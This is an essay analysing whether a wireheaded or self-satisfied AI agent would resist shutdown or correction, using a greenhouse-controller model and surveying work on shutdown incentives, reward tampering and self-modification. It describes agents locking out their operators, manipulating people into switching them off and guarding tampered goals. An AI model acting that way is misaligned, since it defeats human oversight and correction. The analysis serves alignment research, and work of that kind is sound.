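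Nick Bostrom proposed something similar in 2014, in a passage that *Reward button alignment* quotes. His AI would get 99% of its possible satisfaction from the first of a series of reward tokens, 99% of the remainder from the second, and so on, which would leave it with little to gain from long-term plans. It would always cooperate if rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carried less than a 1% risk. He too saw that the AI might not trust its operators to deliver the tokens.

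Trust is a bigger problem for an agent that has satisfied itself. Nobody promised the greenhouse controller 15 °C, and the grower will restore the original target as soon as he notices the change. Suppose the controller estimates only a 30% chance that he won't. Even a lock that works 40% of the time would then give it better odds of keeping the new target, provided that a failed attempt doesn't leave it worse off. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* argues that satisfying a model's desire for reward neutralises that desire only if the model is confident of getting the maximum whatever it does, and the controller can't be confident of that.

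### What an agent needs in order to defend itself

An agent would defend its satisfaction only if it cares about the future, has a model of what threatens that satisfaction, can act on that model, and would lose something if the satisfaction ended.

An agent with a discount factor of zero has no reason to defend its future satisfaction, because it values only the reward for the current step. A 10% chance of losing all later rewards doesn't affect its choices. Some researchers try to build something close to this. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, David Lindner describes training agents "myopically" while people judge whether the agents' plans are good in the long run.

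An agent can model threats to its satisfaction only if it can still think after satisfying itself. In *AGI and Wireheading*, one participant observes that people on an intense drug high can't think straight. If an AI were like that, someone could simply turn it off. But if its designers had built it so that its reward didn't interfere with its reasoning, it could take control of its off-switch. To defend its satisfaction, the agent also needs some way to act, though not necessarily by force. Another participant points out that drug addicts usually hide their addiction from their families rather than imprison them.

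Whether an agent loses anything when its satisfaction ends depends on what it values. For shutdown, it also depends on the reward formula. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. That might create a different problem, since Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Correction needn't be a loss either, since Clark's argument applies to agents that regard their goal as settled. If the controller took the grower's 20 °C as evidence about the right temperature, it would have a reason to give him access to the settings.

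Here is how three greenhouse controllers compare, each with its target already at 15 °C:

| | Thermostat | Controller with a weather forecast | Planner that also models the grower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the future | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threats in its model | None | Frost, sun | Frost, sun, the grower |
| What it can operate | Heater | Heater, vents | Heater, vents, settings |
| Loses by its own measure if the drive rises | No, it only reacts | Yes | Yes |
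| When a frost comes | Heats afterwards | Closes the vents beforehand | Closes the vents beforehand |
| When the grower restores 20 °C | Heats to 20 °C | Heats to 20 °C | May have locked him out |

The thermostat defends its target quite reliably, but only reactively. It has a means of acting but nothing else that anticipatory defence needs. It doesn't compare possible futures, so a high drive switches on the heater but doesn't count as a loss in any decision. The controller with the forecast meets all four conditions for anticipatory defence against frost, but it doesn't interfere with the grower, because he isn't in its model and it can't change the settings.

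## Does the answer depend on how reward is computed?

Yes, especially for shutdown. Two greenhouse controllers with the same thermometer, the same lowered target and a drive of zero can still differ in whether they resist being switched off, just because one of them gets a constant bonus at every step.

### Three formulas

Take three controllers that have each lowered their target to 15 °C in a house that is at 15 °C. They compute their reward for a step as follows:

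- A, drive reduction: r = D before − D after
- B, a standing penalty: r = −D after
- C, a standing bonus: r = 1 − D after

Formula A is Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction rule. Formula B penalizes the controller for its drive on every step, and formula C adds a bonus of 1 to B. If nothing ever happens in the greenhouse, the drive-reduction and penalty controllers get 0 on every step and the bonus controller gets 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus controller's discounted future reward totals 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

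Suppose that a controller gets zero reward for ever after shutdown. Suppose also that retargeting is permanent: the grower puts the target back to 20 °C, and the controller can then neither heat the house nor change the setting, so the drive stays at 1. For a disturbance, let a burst of sunshine warm the house to 20 °C, after which the controller opens the vents and has the house back at 15 °C one step later. Each controller then loses the following amounts, compared with a future in which nothing happens. (The figures are a worked example rather than a published result.)

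| Event | A: drive reduction | B: penalty | C: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Permanent retargeting | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Disturbance of one unit, cancelled at the next step | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Shutdown lowers the bonus controller's return by 100, because the controller would otherwise have received 1 on every step. It doesn't lower the other controllers' returns, since they would have received nothing anyway. Under retargeting, the drive-reduction controller loses 1 when the gap opens and nothing afterwards, since a gap that stays the same size earns zero. The penalty controller receives −1 on every step while the gap lasts, and the bonus controller misses its reward of 1 on each of those steps. When the sun comes out, the drive-reduction controller loses 1 and regains it one step later at a discount, for a net loss of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

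Much of the dispute arises because people assume different ways of computing reward, so both sides can be right about their own agent. The argument that a satisfied agent has nothing left to gain fits drive reduction. The agents that Wei Dai, and separately Ring and Orseau, expected to defend themselves collect their maximum reward on every step, like the bonus controller.

The penalty controller would give up nothing to keep its power supply but up to 100 to keep the grower out of its settings, so it fits neither picture. An agent's acceptance of shutdown is therefore weak evidence that it will accept correction. But the figure of 100 assumes that the controller can't close the gap. If it can heat the house by one degree per step after the retargeting, the losses shrink to about 0.03 for drive reduction and about 3 for the other two.

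### The ceiling on drive reduction

The zero in the first column isn't an accident of the example. Over three steps without discounting, the drive-reduction rewards are

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

because every drive in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. With discounting the middle terms don't cancel completely, but the total is still the starting drive minus a weighted sum of the later drives, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theorem. A drive is never negative, so however long the run and whatever the agent does, it can't collect more than its starting drive. Metoyer proves this for a run of any length and uses it to interpret experiments with simulated agents. Keramati and Gutkin's own proof deals only with paths that end at the set-point, so it doesn't cover an agent that someone switches off partway.

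A self-satisfied agent starts from a drive of zero, so the most reward it can get is zero. Shutdown also gives zero reward. No future the agent could arrange is better than shutdown, so it has no reason to resist.

Before it lowered its target, the drive-reduction controller did stand to lose reward from shutdown. With the target at 20 °C and the house at 15 °C, its expected reward from heating was about 0.98. Lowering the target gives it the whole reward at once, so it has no more to gain by staying on. While the house is cold, the penalty controller does better if it is switched off, because heating the house over five steps incurs 1.98 in penalties.

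The formulas disagree only about endings. Let S be the discounted sum of all the drives a controller will have from now on. If it runs for ever, its total reward is

- A: D₀ − 0.01 × S
- B: −S
- C: 100 − S

All three totals rise as S falls, so the three controllers would rank any two plans in the same order, provided that neither plan ends in shutdown. This is also why the drive-reduction controller's losses from retargeting and disturbance are exactly a hundredth of the penalty controller's. The difference in scale would matter if the small action penalty used earlier applied. Installing a lock with an action penalty of 0.05 would then benefit the penalty controller even if the lock prevented only one disturbance, but it would benefit the drive-reduction controller only if the lock prevented more than five.

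A higher discount factor widens the gap between the columns. Thornley proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate its shutdown button. The bonus controller fits this pattern, since at a discount factor of 0.999 shutdown reduces its total discounted reward by 1,000. The drive-reduction controller has less incentive to prevent a disturbance as it becomes more patient, and at the same discount factor the disturbance reduces its total by only 0.001. With no discounting, it would have no incentive to prevent any temporary disturbance. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which every climb can be made up by a later descent, so the total depends only on where the walk starts and ends. They see this as a danger for an animal, which might wander far from its set-point and die on the way.

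Lowering the target produces reward because the software measures the drive before the change against the old target and the drive after it against the new one. The ceiling depends on the same method. If the software instead measured both against the target in force at the end of the step, changing the target would produce no reward. But the ceiling would also disappear, because the drive at the end of one step would no longer equal the drive at the start of the next, and the terms wouldn't cancel.

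The controller could exploit this. It heats the house to 20 °C, sets the target to 15 °C, lets the house cool, sets the target back to 20 °C, and starts again. If heating and cooling take five steps each, it earns about 0.98 for every six steps, which comes to

0.98 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 16.7

That controller is permanently busy, and shutdown would cost it nearly 17. A designer who changed the bookkeeping to stop the controller from profiting by a lower target would have given it a reason to keep itself running. (How an agent judges a change before making it is a separate matter from how the software scores the step.)

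### A 1% chance of trouble

In a greenhouse with no disturbances, shutdown makes no difference to the drive-reduction and penalty controllers. If each step instead has a 1% chance of the one-step disturbance in the table, the expected drive on any step is 0.01, and the discounted sum over all future steps is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The penalty controller's future is then worth −1, the drive-reduction controller's −0.01, and the bonus controller's 99.

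Shutdown still gives a reward of 0, so the drive-reduction and penalty controllers do slightly better if someone switches them off, while the bonus controller would lose 99. The drive-reduction controller's preference for shutdown is so weak that losing 0.01 in reaching its own off switch would cancel the gain.

A small bonus is also enough to reverse this. If the bonus is b per step instead of 1, staying on is worth 100b − 1, which is positive when b is above 0.01. A designer who adds 0.02 to every reward, even for an unrelated reason, therefore changes the controller from mildly favoring shutdown to mildly resisting it.

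### Martin, Everitt and Hutter's theorems

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a more general version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study idealised agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learner that no real computer could run. Such an agent assigns probabilities to its possible next observations, and these may add up to less than 1. If it gives three possible observations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, they interpret the missing 0.1 as its probability of dying before its next observation.

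They show that an agent that maximises reward values this kind of death exactly as it would value a state that gives zero reward for ever. Nobody has to program that zero in, because an empty stream of rewards adds up to zero.

Two theorems follow for an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists. Both results hold because death is worth 0, so the sign of the rewards determines whether living is worth more or less. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome under the usual reward range of 0 to 1 and the best under a range of −1 to 0.

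The reversal is surprising because in standard reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best behaviour. Martin and colleagues describe the reversal as an effect of such transformations in general, but only adding a constant can produce it, because multiplying by a positive number scales the value of living without changing its sign.

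*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a risky one with a reward of 2 but a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. With the paper's discounting, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 2 from both rewards changes these values to −1 and 0, so the agent now prefers the risk, even though the difference between the two rewards is unchanged.

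The theorems assume a known environment, bounded rewards, and at least one available action with a nonzero value. The bonus controller meets these assumptions as long as its drive never goes above 1. If the greenhouse were more than 5 °C from the target, the controller's reward would turn negative and the first theorem would no longer apply. The penalty controller in a perfectly quiet greenhouse doesn't meet the last assumption, because every sensible action has a value of 0, the same as death. With a 1% risk of disturbance, every way of staying on has a negative value and the reasoning behind the second theorem holds, even though the theorem requires negative rewards and the rewards on quiet steps are zero. Neither theorem covers the drive-reduction controller, whose rewards can have either sign and whose behavior is instead explained by the ceiling.

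Both theorems also concern certain and immediate death. In most decisions about self-defence, an agent faces some probability of shutdown that it could reduce by giving up some reward, so the size of the rewards matters as well as their sign.

Martin and colleagues found that when AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path falls to zero in the long run, whatever the true chance is. AIXI revises its beliefs by comparing what it observes with what each hypothesis predicted. It never observes its own death, so every risky step it survives makes it more confident that there was no risk. It may still believe that some action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A bonus controller that learned this way, in a greenhouse where the grower cut the power on 1% of days, would come to believe that he never cuts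 it, and so would see little point in stopping him. To expect the shutdown, it would need another source of information, such as seeing him switch off the controller next door.

### Is zero the right value for shutdown?

Much of this depends on giving shutdown a value of zero, which is standard practice in reinforcement learning. When a training episode ends, programmers treat the agent as having entered a final state that gives no reward, and they usually don't think of this as a choice they are making.

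That choice affects how real learning programs behave. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn to imitate an expert, where the reward for each step depends on how much it looks like something the expert would do. In a common version of the method, this reward can't be negative. In the paper's example, the expert walks from the first of three locations to the second and then to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of about 0.3 for the first step and 0.477 for the last, the expert's route earns 0.77. An agent that steps back from the second location to the first and repeats the approach earns 1.06, even though the backward step earns no reward, so delaying the end increases its total.

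With rewards that are always negative, agents tend to finish early to escape further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias, and calls the opposite tendency, to prolong an episode when rewards are always positive, survival bias. Kostrikov and colleagues address the problem by learning a reward for the final state from the expert's behaviour instead of assuming it is zero. These findings concern the end of an episode in a simulated task, and an agent trained that way might not treat a real power cut as the same thing. But they show that assigning zero to the final state can affect how ordinary learners behave, so the theorems are relevant beyond agents that nobody can build.

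There is a case for valuing shutdown at zero, since an agent that cares only about the rewards it receives gets none afterward. But the zero point of the reward scale was arbitrary until someone gave it this meaning. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) similarly objects to the idea that zero carries "no information". A zero at the end is worse than any other reward the agent could get if those are all positive, and better if they are all negative.

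Wyeth and Hutter question the earlier step of reading the missing probability in AIXI's beliefs as a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to match. The missing probability could equally reflect ignorance, because some of the hypotheses the agent is considering stop making predictions. Anyone who keeps the death reading has to assign a value to every history that breaks off, and zero is only one possibility.

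For the greenhouse, the choice depends on whether the controller's objective is the temperature of the house or its own reward. If it is the temperature, the drive continues after the power goes off. Suppose the unheated house cools to 10 °C and stays there. The drive then remains at one unit forever, which gives the three controllers penalties of 1, 100 and 100, the same as permanent retargeting. Shutdown is now another lasting disturbance, and the formulas no longer give conflicting results for it. But even the drive-reduction controller now has a reason to keep itself running.

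People may not value the time after shutdown at zero either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers systems that learn a reward function from people's judgements about which of two short runs is better. Setting the reward after the end to zero assumes that these people also value that time at zero, but they may not if, for example, finishing frees the agent for other useful work.

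With a small change to formula A, the controller's incentives can depend on the state in which a run ends. Programmers often speed up learning with potential-based reward shaping, which rewards an agent for progress. In the greenhouse, the reward would be D before minus γ times D after. Over an endless run these rewards add up to the starting drive, whatever the controller does. A self-satisfied controller that the grower retargets loses 0.99 when the gap opens, then receives 0.01 on every step for ever, which is worth 0.99, so it has no reason to defend its target. It also accepts shutdown when its drive is zero. But if someone shuts it down after retargeting, while the gap is still open, it loses the rewards it had yet to receive. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the general problem. Shaping of this kind is guaranteed not to alter an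 agent's best behaviour if the run is endless or ends in a state whose potential is zero, but the guarantee can fail if the run ends in any other state.

Shutdown resistance may still be likely, but an argument for it has to include an assumption about what the agent compares shutdown with. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more broadly that the assumptions behind the problem need further defence before the problem can support fears of an existential catastrophe.

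### Giving an agent the goal of shutdown

If the sign of the reward can make an agent prefer shutdown, a designer might choose that sign on purpose. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent competent enough to find a way to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to end itself.

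Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop the idea into a full proposal. Their AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and its designers put obstacles in the way. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the AI access to it in exchange for useful work. The AI does the work as long as it can't hack. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so its owners discover the dangerous ability without anyone getting hurt.

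The penalty controller would never heat a cold house if it could reach an off switch, because shutting down gives it a reward of 0 and heating gives it −1.98. Heating is its best option only when obstacles keep the switch out of reach.

They also expect an AI whose goal is to shut down to be less prone to what they call entrenchment. An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may go on checking and making spares forever. By contrast, an AI that has shut down can't do anything more, and while it is still thinking it can be sure that it hasn't shut down yet. The advantage is smaller if the goal is a temporary shutdown, since the AI might first set up defences to stop anyone disabling it permanently while it was off.

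The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that an AI that wants people to switch it off will manipulate them into doing so, by being as annoying or frightening as necessary. Goldstein and Robinson think this would show that the designers had built the obstacles badly, and would leave the designers well placed to try again. If an AI that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures, its owners switch it off and adjust the next version. They could also respond to bad behaviour by gradually cutting the AI's computing power until it has too little to manipulate anyone but is still not quite off.

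This is a fair answer for an AI whose worst threat is an unpleasant picture. It is much less convincing for an AI that can do serious damage before anyone can shut it down, because the designers learn from their mistake only after the damage. Goldstein and Robinson concede that building adequate obstacles for a superintelligent AI might prove impossible, though they doubt that anyone could easily show this.

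Other ways of getting the goal wrong would make the AI dangerous even without manipulation. Conitzer, who discusses a similar proposal, points out that an AI could shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first release other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI might regard all its copies as itself and try to destroy them all. Training could also instil the wrong goal. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent meant to seek shutdown might come to value the steps towards it. It could then stay on indefinitely, collecting reward for approaching shutdown without ever reaching it.

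Goldstein and Robinson accept that, even if everything goes right, their AI might still defend its shutdown goal against people who try to remove it, because losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down. On their account, the AI is safe because people can always switch it off, not because they can correct it.

How much the penalty controller would give up to keep the grower out of its settings depends on whether it can switch itself off. If it has to keep running with the gap, it loses 100 from permanent retargeting. If it can switch itself off on the next step, it loses only 1, so it would give up very little to prevent the change. The off switch makes no difference to the bonus controller, which gets 0 per step after retargeting whether it keeps running or shuts down, and so loses 100 either way.

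## Does it matter what the agent changed and how it judges changes?

What the agent changed matters because a frost can still take the temperature below a lowered target, whereas no temperature can leave an agent unsatisfied if it accepts them all. How the agent compares futures matters too, because an agent that strongly protects its target would usually have refused to lower it. Anyone who expects an agent to defend itself after lowering its target therefore has to explain how it came to do so.

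### Five changes

The greenhouse controller starts with the house at 15 °C, a target of 20 °C and a drive of 1. Instead of lowering the target to 15 °C, it could widen its tolerance, so that its drive counts only the degrees beyond a margin on either side of the target. With a margin of 5 °C around 20 °C, the house at 15 °C would produce no drive, and a frost that cooled it to 13 °C would produce a drive of 0.4, the same as with the lowered target. But if a sunny afternoon warmed the house to 20 °C, the drive would be 0 with the wider margin and 1 with the lowered target. With a margin of 100 °C, no weather would produce any drive.

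The controller could also copy the latest thermometer reading into the settings as its target at every step. A frost then produces a drive of 0.4, which drops to zero at the next copy. If the grower enters 20 °C, the next copy overwrites it. To correct the controller, he would have to find and remove the copying rule.

An agent could also fix its error reading at zero. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a similar case. The agent moves around a grid, and one tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶, whatever happens in the grid. That is the largest number the program can use and far more than any ordinary reward there.

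Setting the discount factor to zero differs from the other changes because it leaves the present error in place. The drive is still 1, and under the drive-reduction rule one step of heating still earns 0.2 immediately, so the controller keeps heating the house. But it wouldn't give up even 0.01 of reward now to close the vents before tomorrow's frost. This change has to be combined with one of the others to produce an agent that has nothing to do now and no interest in what happens later.

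| Change | Drive if the house cools to 13 °C | Drive if the grower enters 20 °C | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved to 15 °C | 0.4 | 1 | Intact |
| Every temperature accepted | 0 | 0, unless he also narrows the margin | Intact, but no temperature is better than another |
| Target copies the thermometer | 0 after the next copy | 0 after the next copy, unless he removes the rule | Intact, but with almost nothing to plan for |
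| Drive fixed at zero | 0 | 0, unless he repairs the reading | Intact, but no temperature is better than another |
| Discount factor set to zero | 1.4 | 1, since the target never changed | One step only |

In the three middle rows the weather no longer matters, as the inertness claim requires. But the grower can still undo the change, and the controller can still forecast what he will do. Whether the controller has a reason to stop him depends on how it compares a future in which he undoes the change with one in which he doesn't.

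### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out three ways of making that comparison. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the agent's goal for the next step. A goal is a utility function, a rule that gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1.

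Write u₁ for the agent's present goal, u₂ for its goal after the next choice, and so on. Write h₁ for what has happened by the end of the first step, h₂ for what has happened by the end of the second, and γ for the discount factor. A hedonistic agent tries to maximise the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

It scores each step by the goal it will have by then. An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both use the present goal throughout:

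u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

The ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present self would choose every later action, even if it changes its goal now, while the realistic agent predicts that its later selves will act on the goals they have then.

For example, let the controller's goal score each step as 1 minus the drive, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it keeps the target at 20 °C, it heats the house by one degree per step, and the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1, … add up to 8.19 after discounting. Suppose it could instead change the target to 15 °C immediately and would then leave the heater off.

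- The hedonistic controller scores a house at 15 °C against a target of 15 °C, gets 1 on every step, and arrives at 10. It lowers the target.
- The ignorant controller expects to go on heating to 20 °C in either case, so both options come to 8.19 and it is indifferent.
- The realistic controller expects the house to stay at 15 °C and scores that against 20 °C, which gives 0. It leaves the target alone.

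Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each type of agent. A hedonistic agent maximizes its value by adopting a goal that scores every situation 1. An ignorant agent gets the same value whether or not it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally makes only modifications that leave its later actions just as good by its original goal. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster.

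Their example of the hedonistic case is a chess program that submits its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command replacing its goal with one that always returns 1. By its new goal it has succeeded, and it only has to make sure nobody restores the old one. A realistic version of the program wouldn't submit the command, because it would see that its later self wouldn't care about winning.

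According to Tomasik, an agent that scores actions after taking them can cheat by choosing one that rewrites the scoring, which is harder to do if the agent scores actions beforehand.

### Which agent would guard the change?

The theorems cover only changes that an agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that they leave out the possibility of someone else changing the goal back, but the greenhouse example is easy to extend. Suppose the controller has a changed goal and the house is at 15 °C. The grower restores the 20 °C target and removes the controller's access to the settings, and the controller then heats the house to 20 °C. Compared with being left alone, each type of controller would lose the following amounts:

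| Type | Would it lower the target by choice? | Loss if its target was 15 °C | Loss if it accepted every temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Yes | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Ignorant | Indifferent | 0 | 0 |
| Realistic | No | 8.19 | 0 |

The hedonistic controller loses 1.81 in both cases because it will judge the future by the restored target and fall short of it for four steps. After that, it will be as satisfied as before. The realistic controller with a target of 15 °C loses much more because it judges the whole future by 15 °C, and a house kept at 20 °C would always miss that target.

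A realistic controller that accepts every temperature loses nothing by being corrected, since it also accepts the temperatures it would produce afterward. It might still resist being switched off, because it loses 10 if it counts the time after shutdown as 0. It loses nothing if its score of 1 also applies to a world in which it no longer runs. For their own agents, Everitt and colleagues consider the worst outcome to be a hedonistic agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards. They also mention a more benign agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down, but they don't work out which conditions lead to each.

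The ignorant controller has no reason to keep the grower out, because it doesn't expect his change to affect what it does. In 2016, Everitt and his co-authors treated this ignorance as a fault. In a later paper on reward tampering, he and other co-authors treat a version of it as a possible safety feature.

### Taking account of one's future self

The later paper starts from a design it calls current-reward-function optimisation, which it credits to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to switch to a function that gives higher rewards, but it may still plan one thing today and do the opposite tomorrow because its reward function has changed in between. The paper calls this time-inconsistency and distinguishes agents that consider it from agents that ignore it.

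They compare the two in the small grid world of rocks and diamonds. The agent is meant to collect diamonds, but by mistake its reward function starts out giving +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the mistake is corrected. There are also tiles that let the agent switch the two numbers itself. Acting optimally, each kind of agent does something different:

- An ordinary reward maximiser sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything.
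- An agent that considers time-inconsistency avoids both the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- An agent that ignores time-inconsistency doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user or to change the numbers, and ends up collecting diamonds.

The agent that collects rocks hasn't tampered with anything, but it is guarding a goal that was wrong from the start. It behaves like the realistic controller with a target of 15 °C. So the fact that an agent hasn't rewritten its own goal is not evidence that it will let other people rewrite it.

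Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these designs depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The grower would probably want the controller to protect its settings from a power surge but still let him change them, and neither design does both. An agent that treats the user's instructions as evidence about an unknown goal comes closer. In the grid world, it visits the user as soon as possible if it knows it can trust the correction. But it may ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative, and it might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more.

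These results also assume, among other things, that the reward function is private, so that changing it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other agents can read it, an agent might change its goal to convince them that it will cooperate. For example, if the grower gave more fuel to controllers with lower targets, the greenhouse controller could have a reason to lower its target even when judging the change by its current target.

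### How could an agent come to guard a lowered target?

The realistic controller would defend a target of 15 °C more strongly than the others, but it would never have lowered the target deliberately. The hedonistic controller would lower it, but would lose less if it were corrected. The defence claim needs an agent that would both lower its target deliberately and defend the new target strongly, and there are several ways to get such an agent.

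An agent could lower its target by mistake. Tomasik expects capable agents to guard their goals more carefully than most people do, but concedes that one might not realise a change to its code would corrupt its goals. The 2016 theorem about realistic agents excludes this, because it assumes the agent knows what each modification will do. If a realistic controller installed an update that accidentally reset its target to 15 °C, it would then judge everything by that target, including the grower's attempts to fix the problem.

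The target could also drift. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee for realistic agents fails if they don't always choose the best action. They consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best value by up to some small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

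ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the most that any agent could earn. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, this limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps. After 67 steps it covers the whole 10.

Discounting is what makes this possible. Suppose the controller is considering a change that would irrevocably replace its target with 15 °C after 66 steps. Even if that cost it everything from then on, the loss would be worth only

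10 × 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.0096

today, which is within its margin of error. It might therefore accept the change. Once the new target is in place, losing it to the grower would cost 8.19, far too much for the same margin to excuse. An agent could therefore be careless enough to let its target slip in the distant future and still careful enough to resist an immediate correction.

Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and doesn't imply every such agent will do so badly. Imperfect knowledge does less harm in their model. An agent that always chooses the best action for a slightly wrong goal can lose at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, and the loss doesn't grow over time.

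Neither accident nor drift makes lowering the target an attractive choice. It does become attractive if the agent's present goal is about the reading rather than the house. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of an agent whose utility in a state s is

u(s) = d(u′(s))

Here u′ is the reward the agent would get without interference, and d is whatever distortion is in place in that state. If d turns every reward into 1, then u(s) = 1 whatever u′ is, so the agent's present goal strongly favours reaching that state. Having the agent judge changes by its present goal therefore isn't enough to prevent tampering.

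A greenhouse controller whose present goal is "keep the stored drive low" would lower its target deliberately. It would also have a reason to guard the new target, because restoring 20 °C would raise the stored drive until the house warmed up. With the scoring used above, it gets 10 if nobody interferes and 8.19 after a correction, the same scores as the hedonistic controller, even though its goal never changes. This makes it the most convincing candidate for the defence claim. It also resembles the reward-maximising agent that Ring and Orseau argued would behave like one that cares only about survival.

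In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) recommends defining an agent's goals in terms of its own model of the world. He gives the example of why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. Using his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health and his wife, and he avoids it because he values them now. An agent with a bad model could still go wrong, but Hibbard thinks its problems would be simpler than wireheading. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair.

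### Would it alter its expectations instead?

In 2019, Wei Dai and another forum commenter discussed whether an AI that hacks its reward would also hack its expectations. Their exchange also centred on the distinction between a goal about the world and a goal about a reading. Dai answered that the AI would judge such a hack by its current expectations, which is easy to illustrate with numbers.

The agent from earlier gets the maximum reward of 1 per step but has a 10% chance of losing everything after each step, so its future is worth about 5.26. If it changes its forecast to show no risk, the real risk remains, and the future is still worth 5.26 by its present forecast. A lock that removes the risk raises the value to 10. The agent would therefore give up some reward to get the lock, but not to get the false forecast. If it judged changes by its future beliefs, as the hedonistic agent judges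 them by its future goals, the false forecast would also look worth 10 and would probably be easier to arrange. The agent would then feel safe while the risk remained, and would have no reason to resist anyone.

The commenter asked why an AI would be careful about its beliefs but careless about its goals. Dai answered that he was talking about agents that maximise a reward signal from outside. A paperclip maximiser can predict that changing its utility function would lead to few paperclips, so it would leave the function alone. A reward maximiser usually can't reason like this, because it doesn't have the reward function inside it and can only predict what reward an action will bring.

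The commenter agreed that Dai's argument applies to some cases, such as a robot whose reward depends on how much blue its camera sees. That robot might hold a blue screen in front of the camera and then try to stop anyone from taking the screen away. The commenter said the robot still reasons as well as it ever did, but somebody gave it a foolish goal. The commenter had been thinking of a robot that rewrites its own code so that its reward is always the same large number. That robot "no longer has any reason to worry about the rest of the world."

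They were describing different changes. The robot with the screen changed what it senses, which works only until someone moves the screen. The commenter's robot rewrote its code to accept any outcome. It is inert only if it applies the new code to every future it considers, including those in which a technician repairs it. If it instead judges those futures by the number it will receive after the repair, it has the same reason to protect its code as the other robot has to protect its screen.

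The commenter also suggested that a robot might rewrite itself by accident. If it doesn't understand that it is part of the world it models, it may notice that a number in a nearby program goes up whenever it gets a reward, and change the number without realising that the program is itself. At the end of the exchange, one participant was still wondering whether an agent would ever do this on purpose.

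### Do trained systems want reward?

Dai's reply assumes an agent that pursues reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning needn't produce such an agent. Turner mainly discusses a common family of training methods that adjust a neural network directly, making actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. In these methods, reward is a signal that changes the network, and the network doesn't have to represent or pursue it.

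Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these changes. It has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no obvious reason to seize it. Pressing the button would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clear up rubbish, which is bad by its present values. Turner thinks most learned goals would lead an intelligent agent to avoid becoming a wireheader for this reason, much as the realistic agent leaves its goal alone.

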